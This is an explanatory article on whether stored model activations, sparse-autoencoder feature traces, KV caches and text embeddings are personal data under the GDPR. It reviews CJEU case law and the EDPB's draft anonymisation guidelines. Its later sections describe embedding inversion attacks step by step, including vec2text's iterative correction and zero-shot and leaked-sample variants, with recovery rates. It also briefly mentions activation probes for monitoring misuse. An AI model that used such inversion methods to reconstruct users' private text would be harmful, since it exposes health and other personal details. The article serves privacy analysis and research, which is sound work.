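# Are Stored Model Activations and Feature Logs Personal Data?

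## What are activations, embeddings and feature logs, and why are they stored?

A language model turns each message into arrays of numbers, then computes further arrays layer by layer to produce a reply. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Most are discarded within seconds, but companies and researchers keep some in search databases, caches that speed up later requests, and datasets for safety research. Privacy law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It is not obvious whether stored activations meet that definition, because the original text may have contained a name or an illness, but nobody can see either by looking at four thousand decimals.

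Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in March and hasn't told her employer. The provider deletes the text of conversations after 30 days, but its safety team keeps the activations from this one to train a detector. Does the provider still hold data about her health after it deletes the text?

The case is invented, but people do tell chatbots such things. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. It found that 7% of the notes contained special-category data, such as facts about health, beliefs or sexuality, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. Health data was the most common kind, appearing in 61% of the notes with special-category data. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the notes, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time.

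Much depends on what exactly the safety team saved, because one message leaves several quite different kinds of record.

### From message to reply

The model first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often use, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then enter the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the residual stream as the model's main information highway.

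Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The vector a layer outputs for a token is called that token's hidden state at that layer. If the woman's message is 20 tokens long, the model computes 640 hidden states for it, or about 2.6 million numbers. Because of attention, a hidden state also contains information from earlier tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "employer" has passed through 32 attention parts, each of which could add information from "diagnosed" and "sclerosis".

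Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Neither changes when new text is added to the end, so the model keeps them in a store called the KV cache instead of processing the earlier text again.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Generating the reply therefore produces activations too, and a reply to this message will very likely mention multiple sclerosis.

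An embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text. Usually a separate model computes it, often by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together, so that a computer can search by meaning instead of by matching words. (Sawant and Krejčí, like many technical writers, also use "embedding" for the per-token vectors at the entrance to a model. Those are a different thing.)

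### Features and probe scores

The separate entries of a hidden state mean little by themselves, because models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions and smear each concept over many entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the smearing. It rewrites a hidden state as a handful of active features out of many thousands, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps, the encoder and the decoder, as

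$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the hidden state, a list of n numbers (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). W_enc is a matrix with M rows and n columns, where M is much larger than n. Each row is a pattern, and multiplying it by x measures how strongly that pattern is present. b_enc is a list of M offsets. The function σ then sets weak results to zero, either everything under a learned threshold or everything except the K largest. The result is f(x), a list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position is a feature, and a feature is active when its number is above zero.

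The decoder turns the feature strengths back into x̂, an approximation of the original hidden state x. Its matrix, W_dec, has n rows and M columns, one column for each feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's strength, adds up the results, and then adds b_dec, a list of n offsets. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of offsets to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂, while a penalty limits the number of active features. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features and aimed for 10 to 150 active ones per token.

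The approximation is never perfect, and how much a set of features preserves depends on the model and on where in it the SAE sits. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced x with x̂ inside a running model and measured how much worse or better it then predicted text. In Llama-3-8B, the substitution worsened predictions less in late layers than in early and middle ones. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made much less difference.

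Features matter for privacy because people give them names. To name a feature, they usually collect texts on which it is strong and texts on which it is weak, then ask a language model what the strong ones have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, lists "Meningitis symptoms" and "Visual deficits" among the features that earlier work found this way. Neuronpedia, a public website, has individual pages for a great many features. One feature is labelled "mentions of cybersecurity threats and measures" and has an activation density of 0.023%, meaning it is active on roughly one token in 4,300.

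A feature trace records which features were active on a text, at which tokens and how strongly. A feature log is a stored collection of these traces. The woman's trace might show a feature for neurological disease at the ninth token and one for workplaces at the last, each with a number for how strongly it was active.

A probe discards much more information, because it is a small classifier that reduces activations to a score, for example for harmful intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that take one hidden state per token from a layer in the middle of the model. The simplest version multiplies each hidden state by a learned list of weights, entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages the results over the tokens. If the final score passes a threshold, the provider can step in. Other probes give a running score,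 such as the one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which returns a number between 0 and 1 after every token.

### How much space each record takes

A conversation of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters of English. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B that stores each number in 2 bytes, one layer of hidden states for that conversation takes 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8.2 MB. If each token has 64 active features, and each feature takes 4 bytes for its number and 2 for its strength, a feature trace takes 1,000 × 64 × 6 bytes, or about 0.38 MB.

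| Record of 1,000 tokens | Size |
| --- | --- |
| The text itself | about 4 KB |
| Hidden states, all 32 layers | about 262 MB |
| Hidden states, one layer | about 8.2 MB |
| Feature trace from one layer | about 384 KB |
| Probe scores, one per token | 2 to 4 KB |
| One embedding of 1,024 numbers | about 2 KB |

The full set of hidden states is about 65,000 times as large as the text. For a single layer, the ratio is about 2,000. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), which describes 256 SAEs trained on this model, gives a single-layer ratio of 4,096 because it counts text at 2 bytes per token.

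The table shows that hidden states and traces are large enough to hold what the user wrote. Even the trace has nearly a hundred times the space needed. An embedding stays at 2 KB whether it represents a sentence or ten pages, so it must lose some of the content of long texts. Size alone doesn't show whether anyone can recover the text. Recovering it requires an inversion attack, a method that reconstructs an input from numbers computed from it, and such attacks work far better on some records than on others.

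At the sizes in the table, a million such conversations would take up 262 TB as hidden states from every layer, 384 GB as feature traces, and a few gigabytes as probe scores. A company that wants a lasting record of its traffic is therefore likely to keep traces and scores, which are cheaper to store. Traces are also the records that come with readable labels.

### Who keeps them, and why

Embeddings are stored in retrieval databases. A firm that wants a chatbot to answer from its own documents splits them into passages, then computes and stores an embedding of each one. When someone asks a question, the system computes the question's embedding, finds the nearest stored embeddings and passes the matching passages to the model. The documents may be product manuals, but they may also be support tickets, emails or patient notes. The firm has to keep the embeddings for as long as the search service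 runs.

Model providers keep KV caches to save money and time. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as instructions or the conversation so far, and storing its keys and values means the provider doesn't have to compute them again. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, customers get up to 95% off the price of reused tokens, and caches last from minutes to hours. The guide describes the cache as holding "key-value (KV) tensors, not the tokens themselves" (a tensor is an array of numbers). This is technically accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the distinction matters in law, which is the same question raised by the safety team's file.

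The largest known stores belong to interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models. An SAE is trained on billions of activations, and computing them is the expensive part. *Gemma Scope* (2024), on Google DeepMind's first public suite of SAEs, reports that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than recomputing them once. The team needed about 100 TiB (a tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte) for one position in one layer of one model, and about 17 PiB, over a hundred times as much, in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor, reports storing about 110 petabytes of data. Smaller groups also store activations. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight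 model.

Researchers don't strictly have to store any of this. He and colleagues computed activations as they went and discarded them after use, because saving them in advance would have taken about 2 TB of storage and very fast disks. As a result, they had to repeat some computation whenever they trained several SAEs on the same layer. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that past a certain number of distinct activations, fresh ones stop improving the SAE much, so a developer can keep a smaller buffer and replay it. Long storage is therefore a trade-off between disk space and repeated computation, which will matter to the legal question of whether it was necessary.

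Most of the text behind these stores is public material such as web pages, books and code, but some comes from real users. McDougall and colleagues tuned the SAEs for chat models on replies to user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between real people and chatbots. Kramár and colleagues included real user traffic, with personally identifying details removed, among the harmless examples for their probes. Alfano and colleagues mention data from deployment alongside synthetic conversations. Developers have a strong and, from a safety point of view, reasonable motive to use real conversations, because a detector developed without data from ordinary users will raise false alarms about them later.

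Organisations also store activations for audits and investigations, because they can help to explain why a model misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used SAE features at OpenAI to look for the mechanisms behind bad answers. Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, and used the pair in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) observes that organisations tend to keep all their logs just in case, because logs are cheap, are useful for debugging and later analysis, and can help a company prove that it followed the rules.

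Monitoring alone doesn't require an archive, because a probe can score a conversation while the model is running, without saving the activations. The log in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source tool for running probes on live traffic, records the shape and number format of each captured array but not its values. An investigator who still has the text and the same version of the model can also recompute the activations. Saved activations are most useful when the text is gone, as in the woman's case on day 31.

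### Activations and weights

Much of the debate over AI and personal data has concerned weights, the fixed numbers that a model learned in training. They come from the whole training set and are the same for every user. If the woman's medical history had been on a web page in the training data, it would have changed billions of weights by tiny amounts, mixed in with the changes from everything else. The model might or might not be able to repeat some of it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that a model need not hold a personal fact as a separate record that someone could look up, which makes it hard to honour a request to see, correct or erase the fact.

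Activations come from one input. The file that the safety team saved exists because she wrote that message, and a different message would have produced a different file. It is very likely stored with a date, and perhaps with an account or conversation number. If somebody kept track of which file came from whom, an engineer can find hers and delete it without changing anything else, so the practical obstacle to erasing weights doesn't arise.

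The tools in between, such as SAEs and probes, have their own weights, which are learned from millions or billions of activations just as a model's weights are learned from its training text. Deleting the woman's activations after training would not change the detector, which would keep any trace of her in its weights.

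## What makes data personal under European law?

The GDPR covers the safety team's file only if it meets the definition of personal data in Article 4(1), "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Data outside the definition are anonymous, and the regulation doesn't apply to them, so the holder needs no legal basis for keeping them and has no duty under the regulation to provide copies or delete them. Applying the definition means asking whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether anyone can tell who that person is.

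Under Recital 26, a passage in the preamble, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data or "another person" could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. That likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the technology of the day. The recital also covers pseudonymised data, such as records in which someone has replaced names with codes and kept the list of codes separately. Such data count as information on an identifiable person if they could be traced back to that person using the list. Lawyers argued for years about who had to be able to do the tracing.

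The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on EU law, has answered this question case by case. Some of the cases concern the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, or a parallel regulation for the EU's own institutions. They still apply to the GDPR because the definition of personal data is essentially the same in all three laws and the CJEU interprets it the same way, as it confirmed in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

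### When information relates to a person

Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script because it believed the script contained no personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed, and the dispute went through the Irish courts to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

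In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that Nowak's exam script was his personal data. The court said information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and the script was linked to Nowak in all three ways. Its content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute had collected it to assess him, and the result could affect whether he entered the profession. The examiner's comments also related to him. Personal data doesn't have to be private, sensitive or objective, so it can include opinions and assessments.

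Information needs only one of the three links to relate to a person. The woman's message about her diagnosis relates to her through its content, so there is no need to consider purpose or effect. Those two matter mostly when information appears to be about something else. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities, gives examples in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A car's service record is about a car, but it relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to check the mechanic's productivity. A taxi firm may collect the positions of its cars only to plan better routes, but the same data show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers through their effect. The EDPB adds that the link can be hidden and may come to light only after some processing, which matters for arrays of numbers.

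In *EDPS v SRB* the CJEU held that a personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses the author's thinking and is therefore "necessarily closely linked to that person". The lower court had erred by requiring an examination of each comment's content, purpose and effect before concluding that it related to the person who wrote it. On that reasoning, a good deal of what people type into chatbots relates to them even when they never mention themselves. It is unclear how far this extends, because the comments in that case came from a formal consultation, and some chatbot requests, such as converting ounces into grams, express very little thinking.

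### Who has to be able to identify the person?

Most of the litigation has been about identifiability. The case that set the pattern was *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). German federal institutions ran public websites and logged every visit, recording the page, any search terms, the time, and the visitor's IP address (the number a network assigns to a connected device). Breyer sued to stop the logging. His IP address was dynamic, meaning that it changed with each new connection. To put a name to a log entry, the institutions needed information that only his internet provider held, namely which customer had been using the address at that moment.

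German scholars disagreed about whether the log is personal data when information is split this way. On the "objective" view, it is personal data for everyone if anyone can identify the visitor. On the "relative" view, it depends on who holds the data, so the same address can be personal data for the internet provider but not for the website.

In *Breyer*, the CJEU asked whether the website operator itself could identify a visitor, but it didn't require the operator to hold the visitor's name or be able to look it up unaided. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, a dynamic IP address is personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. German law appeared to offer such means. After a cyberattack, the operator could go to the authorities, who could then obtain the customer's details from the provider and prosecute.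 *Breyer* also held, and later judgments repeat, that a means doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

Three later cases clarified whose ability to identify a person counts. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), an association of parts dealers wanted vehicle data from the truck maker Scania, including each vehicle's identification number. The number describes a truck, but someone with the registration papers can connect it to an owner. The CJEU later summarised the ruling as saying that impersonal data can become personal when the holder makes them available to people who are reasonably able to identify someone. The data are then personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the holder. A company therefore has to consider who will receive its data as well as what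 is in its own files.

*IAB Europe* (2024) concerned a string of characters that records which uses of their data a website visitor has agreed to. The string can identify a visitor when combined with an IP address, but not by itself. IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, didn't have the IP addresses, but its members did, and its rules entitled it to ask them for identifying information. The CJEU therefore treated the visitors as identifiable for IAB Europe. The means of identifying them came from the organisation's own membership rules, rather than through the public authorities as in *Breyer*.

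*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about a researcher it suspected of misusing a grant. The release left out her name but gave details about her. The CJEU examined whether readers could reasonably identify her, for instance by combining those details with material on the internet. The EDPB notes that press releases go to journalists, so the relevant readers included investigative reporters, who are better at identifying people than the average person. Anyone who publishes data therefore has to consider whether skilled readers could identify the people it describes, even if casual readers could not.

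### EDPS v SRB

*EDPS v SRB*, which the CJEU decided on 4 September 2025, concerned an organisation that stripped the names from its data, kept the key, and gave the rest to someone else. None of the cases above directly decided what happens in that situation.

When the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote off the holdings of its shareholders and some creditors. It later invited them to comment on whether they should get compensation. They had to prove their identity to register. In the next phase, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to its author. The SRB sent 1,104 of these comments, with the codes but without the names, to Deloitte, which had valued the bank.

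Some participants complained that the SRB had never told them that Deloitte would see their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that it had given Deloitte no personal data.

The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data are always personal, for everyone, because a key exists somewhere. The EDPB supported this view and warned that the alternative would let companies share or publish pseudonymised data, or send them abroad, free of the GDPR's restrictions. This is a serious worry, since people may be just as exposed after a transfer as before it. The CJEU nevertheless rejected the argument, reasoning that if pseudonymised data were automatically personal for everyone, the recital's test of reasonably likely means would have no practical effect. The law also requires holders to do things such as informing the people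 concerned, which it can't sensibly demand of an organisation that has no way of finding out who they are.

The comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not reconnect them with the names while handling them and could not identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking against other data. The CJEU didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, because the SRB lost for a different reason. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the data is collected. The SRB knew who the commenters were at that point, so the duty applied regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify them.

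The CJEU sent the rest of the case back to the lower court. The parties withdrew that part on 19 December 2025, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *It's nothing personal* (2025), and the CJEU's judgment stands.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as a victory for the relative view. That seems right, but the Court's version of that view extends beyond the first recipient. Following *Scania*, the CJEU added that if a recipient might pass the data on, and it "cannot be ruled out" that the next organisation has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the next organisation does with them.

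### Why a processor takes the controller's perspective

The same records can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts don't identify anyone by themselves, and the institute decides how to use them and will never send them back. Whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could find out who the patients are. They remain personal data for the hospital, which still has the full records.

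The answer changes if the recipient works on someone else's behalf. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. When an online shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the shop is the controller and the agency is a processor. According to the EDPB, the agency has to judge the records from the shop's position, so if the shop can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency can't identify anyone. Otherwise a controller could escape much of the law by outsourcing its work to a firm that can't identify the people in the data.

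It isn't clear which side of this line Deloitte was on. The EDPS had argued that Deloitte wasn't a controller and was working under contract to the SRB, but the CJEU found it unnecessary to examine the point. If the EDPS was right, the EDPB's rule would make the comments personal data in Deloitte's hands, and the conditions about what Deloitte could find out wouldn't apply. A company's contractual role may therefore matter more than its technical abilities when it stores or analyses data for clients.

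### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion on anonymisation. It accepted comments until 30 October 2026, and no final version appears to have followed, so the details could still change. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the authorities that enforce the GDPR intend to apply it.

The draft takes a broad view of identification. Even without a name, it is enough to distinguish a person from others in a given context in a way that allows them to be treated differently. On a street full of people in black suits and people with dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits that description. An advertising firm that recognises visitors by their browser settings and picks adverts for each of them has identified them, even if it never learns who they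 are.

For data to be anonymous, the EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero. Holders should consider everyone who might access the data, which can include rogue employees, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. Holders may generally assume that people obey the law, unless evidence such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches suggests otherwise. A contract that forbids re-identification counts for less than a legal ban and can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB is also wary of the argument that nobody would bother, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. It expects AI, especially AI agents, to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. Because data that are anonymous today can become personal again, it recommends checking from time to time.

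This threshold is in tension with the phrase "cannot be ruled out", which the draft takes from *EDPS v SRB*. Very little can be ruled out, so if the phrase applied everywhere, hardly any detailed dataset would be anonymous. The draft limits this effect by making the first test whether the holder is reasonably likely to transfer the data. The stricter wording applies only after that test, to what the recipient could do.

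A holder can make the assessment in two ways. The contextual approach follows the legal standard and looks separately at each organisation or person who might identify someone. It is precise, but the holder can easily overlook what one of them knows and wrongly declare the data anonymous. The simplified approach ignores such differences and asks whether somebody with the necessary information and tools could identify a person. It may lead the holder to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB stresses that the simplified approach is not an alternative legal standard, and that an outsider can't use it to prove that a company has broken the GDPR. A holder can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one only if a problem comes up.

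Both approaches use the same three criteria. Data meet the first, No Record Isolation, if they contain no combination of values that is unique to one person. *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, describes the EDPB's example of five patient records with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis. Every combination is unique, so the data fail. Records that contain more information are more likely to fail, and long records about individuals very often will.

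Data meet the No Linkage criterion if nobody can match a record, "with certainty or high likelihood", to a record of the same person in another dataset, as the law firm William Fry puts it in *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*. The EDPB's example is a board game shop that removes the names from its sales records and then has to check the records against a public website where customers list the games they own.

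No Inference is the most complicated. Data fail it if someone can draw a conclusion from them that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one is also liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it depends on the data in question, so that general knowledge or facts about the population wouldn't have been enough. From "green is a popular colour" one may guess that Connor likes green, but the guess reveals nothing about Connor that came from Connor's own data. Suppose instead that a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six of them and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both documents knows that the sixth earns €70,000. Both contain only totals, and they still give away one person's salary. (Where it's hard to trace how someone reached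 a conclusion, the EDPB suggests repeating the exercise without the person's data.)

When data fail a criterion, the holder must check whether the failure lets someone identify a person, because failure alone doesn't prove that the data are personal. For instance, two datasets that match on sex, year of birth and part of a postcode fail No Linkage. But if several people share those values and the second dataset adds nothing that tells them apart, the match identifies nobody. The holder should then run the three criteria again on the combined data. Similarly, a re-identification method that gets one employee's salary right doesn't count if nobody can tell which employee that is. But if a method reliably identifies even one person, the dataset isn't anonymous, because everyone in it must be protected. Unless the holder separates the personal records from the others, the GDPR applies to the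 whole dataset.

Passing all three criteria carries more weight, but the draft is inconsistent about how much. Its summary describes such data as "safely considered anonymous", but elsewhere they only "may be regarded as anonymous". In *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the law firm Sidley noted a similar inconsistency.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, while the EDPB was drafting, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have added to Article 4(1) that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else does.

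Much of this restates *EDPS v SRB*. The accompanying recital, in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), repeats the judgment's wording about "all cases" and "every person". But the proposal departed from the case law on onward transfers. If an organisation passed information to others who could identify the person, the information would become personal data only for those recipients. Under *Scania*, it also becomes personal data, indirectly, for the organisation that passes it on. The Commission also wanted the power to specify, in an implementing act, when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

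In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that the negative wording was likely to make the law less certain. They also thought that the Commission shouldn't decide by implementing act what data is no longer personal, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. More than 130 civil society organisations and unions called the whole package the largest rollback of digital rights that the EU had attempted, according to Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. An analysis in the National Law Review argued that a definition focused on identification could miss cases where a company may be unable to identify someone by name but still uses a persistent identifier to track them and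 make decisions about them.

The Commission did not persuade the member states either. A compromise text from the Council's presidency (2026), dated 20 February, proposed deleting the new definition, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In written comments in March, Austria also welcomed the deletion, and France welcomed keeping the current definition as the CJEU had most recently interpreted it. Poland was open to a solution that left the definition unchanged, while Sweden still wanted to clarify it.

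On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not agreed a position by then and appears not to have done so since. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to the campaign group noyb in *Ranking* (2026). Parliament's June 2026 vote on AI rules concerned a separate proposal to simplify the AI Act. Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until Parliament settles its position. For now, the existing definition applies, as interpreted by the CJEU.

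## How much text can be recovered from a stored embedding?

Whether the GDPR covers a stored embedding depends partly on what someone could learn from it with reasonable effort. Research since 2020 has shown that the embedding of a short text can reveal much of its content, but there is less evidence for long texts. Developers have often assumed that embeddings reveal very little. Some companies send them to an outside database host and keep the text to themselves, on the theory that the host then holds only numbers.

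### From sets of words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a model to guess which words a sentence contained, but not their order, from its embedding alone. They made the training data by running ordinary sentences through the embedding model, then tested the attack on 100,000 other sentences from books. The F1 score was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. This score combines the share of guessed words that were right with the share of original words that the attack found. Training on Wikipedia instead of books made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need training text that resembles the target.

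A sentence's embedding can also often reveal who wrote it, even if the sentence contains no name. With only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a classifier using embeddings was 1.5 to 3 times as good as earlier methods of analysing style at matching sentences to hundreds of possible authors.

A set of words leaves a lot open. "Doctor", "patient" and "sued" don't tell anyone who sued whom. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, went after the whole text in the right order. Their method, vec2text, searches for the text x whose embedding is most similar to the stored vector e:

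$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Here φ is the embedding model, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text starts with a guess and improves it:

1. A language model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings reads e and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model, which gives a new vector ê.
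3. A second language model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the wording of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. In the most thorough version, the attacker keeps several candidate texts in each round, choosing those with embeddings closest to e.

One example is a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess got his name right but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right year and profession but the wrong day, and it gave the town as "Egeland". The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

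Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about 130 characters) from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model. These texts came from Wikipedia, as did the training texts. The first guess was almost never exact, so nearly all the exact matches came from Vec2text's later corrections. For text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model from OpenAI, the exact recovery rate was 61% at about 32 tokens and 8% at about 81, though most of the individual words were still right at the longer length.

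Embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices, and the slowest training run took about two days on four graphics processors (GPUs). Under Recital 26, holders should consider cost and time, among other factors, and neither is much of an obstacle here.

### Later tests of vec2text

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the experiments with the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released. They got 94% instead of the original 92%, and 8.1% instead of 8.0%. They couldn't check the 61% result because the inversion model behind it was never public. The model for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts they tried it on.

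Inversion models worked best on texts of the length they were trained on. An attacker can get around this by training a model for each length, so we can infer little from this limit about how much information an embedding contains. But anyone who runs a single downloaded tool on a database of texts of different lengths should expect a recovery rate much lower than 92%.

The replication was also less successful on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its scores matched the original paper's on short questions from Quora, but on a biomedical collection its F1 score was 43 out of 100, compared with 60 in the original. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used different versions of the model and, for some datasets, samples as small as 90 texts.

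In a harder test, on passwords from a 2015 leak, vec2text recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "josue12"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 embeddings. A password has little meaning for an embedding to summarise, so the embedding must also preserve some of the exact characters. Embeddings may preserve customer numbers and phone numbers in the same way.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text to recover text from the embeddings of two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long so that differences in length wouldn't distort the comparison. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

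| Exact matches | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are well below 92%, but the search was much lighter, with at most five corrections and one candidate at a time. A longer search would probably raise them. However, the experiment had no control in which the attack received the wrong embedding, so it is unclear how many matches came from the language model's tendency to produce common phrasing. That could matter a lot for the health category, where many prompts may share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of".

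Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they tested only one attack and trained it once per model. Their health texts were prompts about health topics, which are quite different from patient records, and they didn't measure whether names, numbers or other sensitive details could be recovered. The 47.4% therefore shows that people can recover short texts from a commercial model's embeddings, but not how often they would learn something private.

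### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text requires query access, meaning the attacker can run texts of their choosing through the model that produced the embedding. A firm that runs a search service has this access because it must embed every new question. A thief or an outside database host might not, but Morris and colleagues consider query access a realistic assumption because so many firms use the same few public models.

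Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, still queried the embedding model but removed the need to train a new attack for each one. In their method, ZSinvert, an ordinary language model generates text token by token, and at each step the attacker keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. The first prompt asks for a story, and later prompts ask for a sentence similar to the best one so far. A separate correction model can then combine the candidates into something closer to the original wording. This model needs to be trained only once, which takes ten minutes, and it also improved results on embedding models that were not used in its training. Reconstructing the opening of an email took about 30 seconds on one GPU.

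Other attacks rely on leaked examples. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) trains an imitation of the embedding model on a small leaked set of texts and their embeddings, so it doesn't need to query the original. The results were rough. It scored 0.22 out of 1 for one set of OpenAI embeddings on a measure of how much of the original word sequence is recovered, according to Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte's *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, where earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million. It learns a linear conversion from the victim's embeddings to those of a model for which the attacker already has a working text generator. *LAGO* (2025) extends this approach to languages with few samples by drawing on their similarity to other languages.

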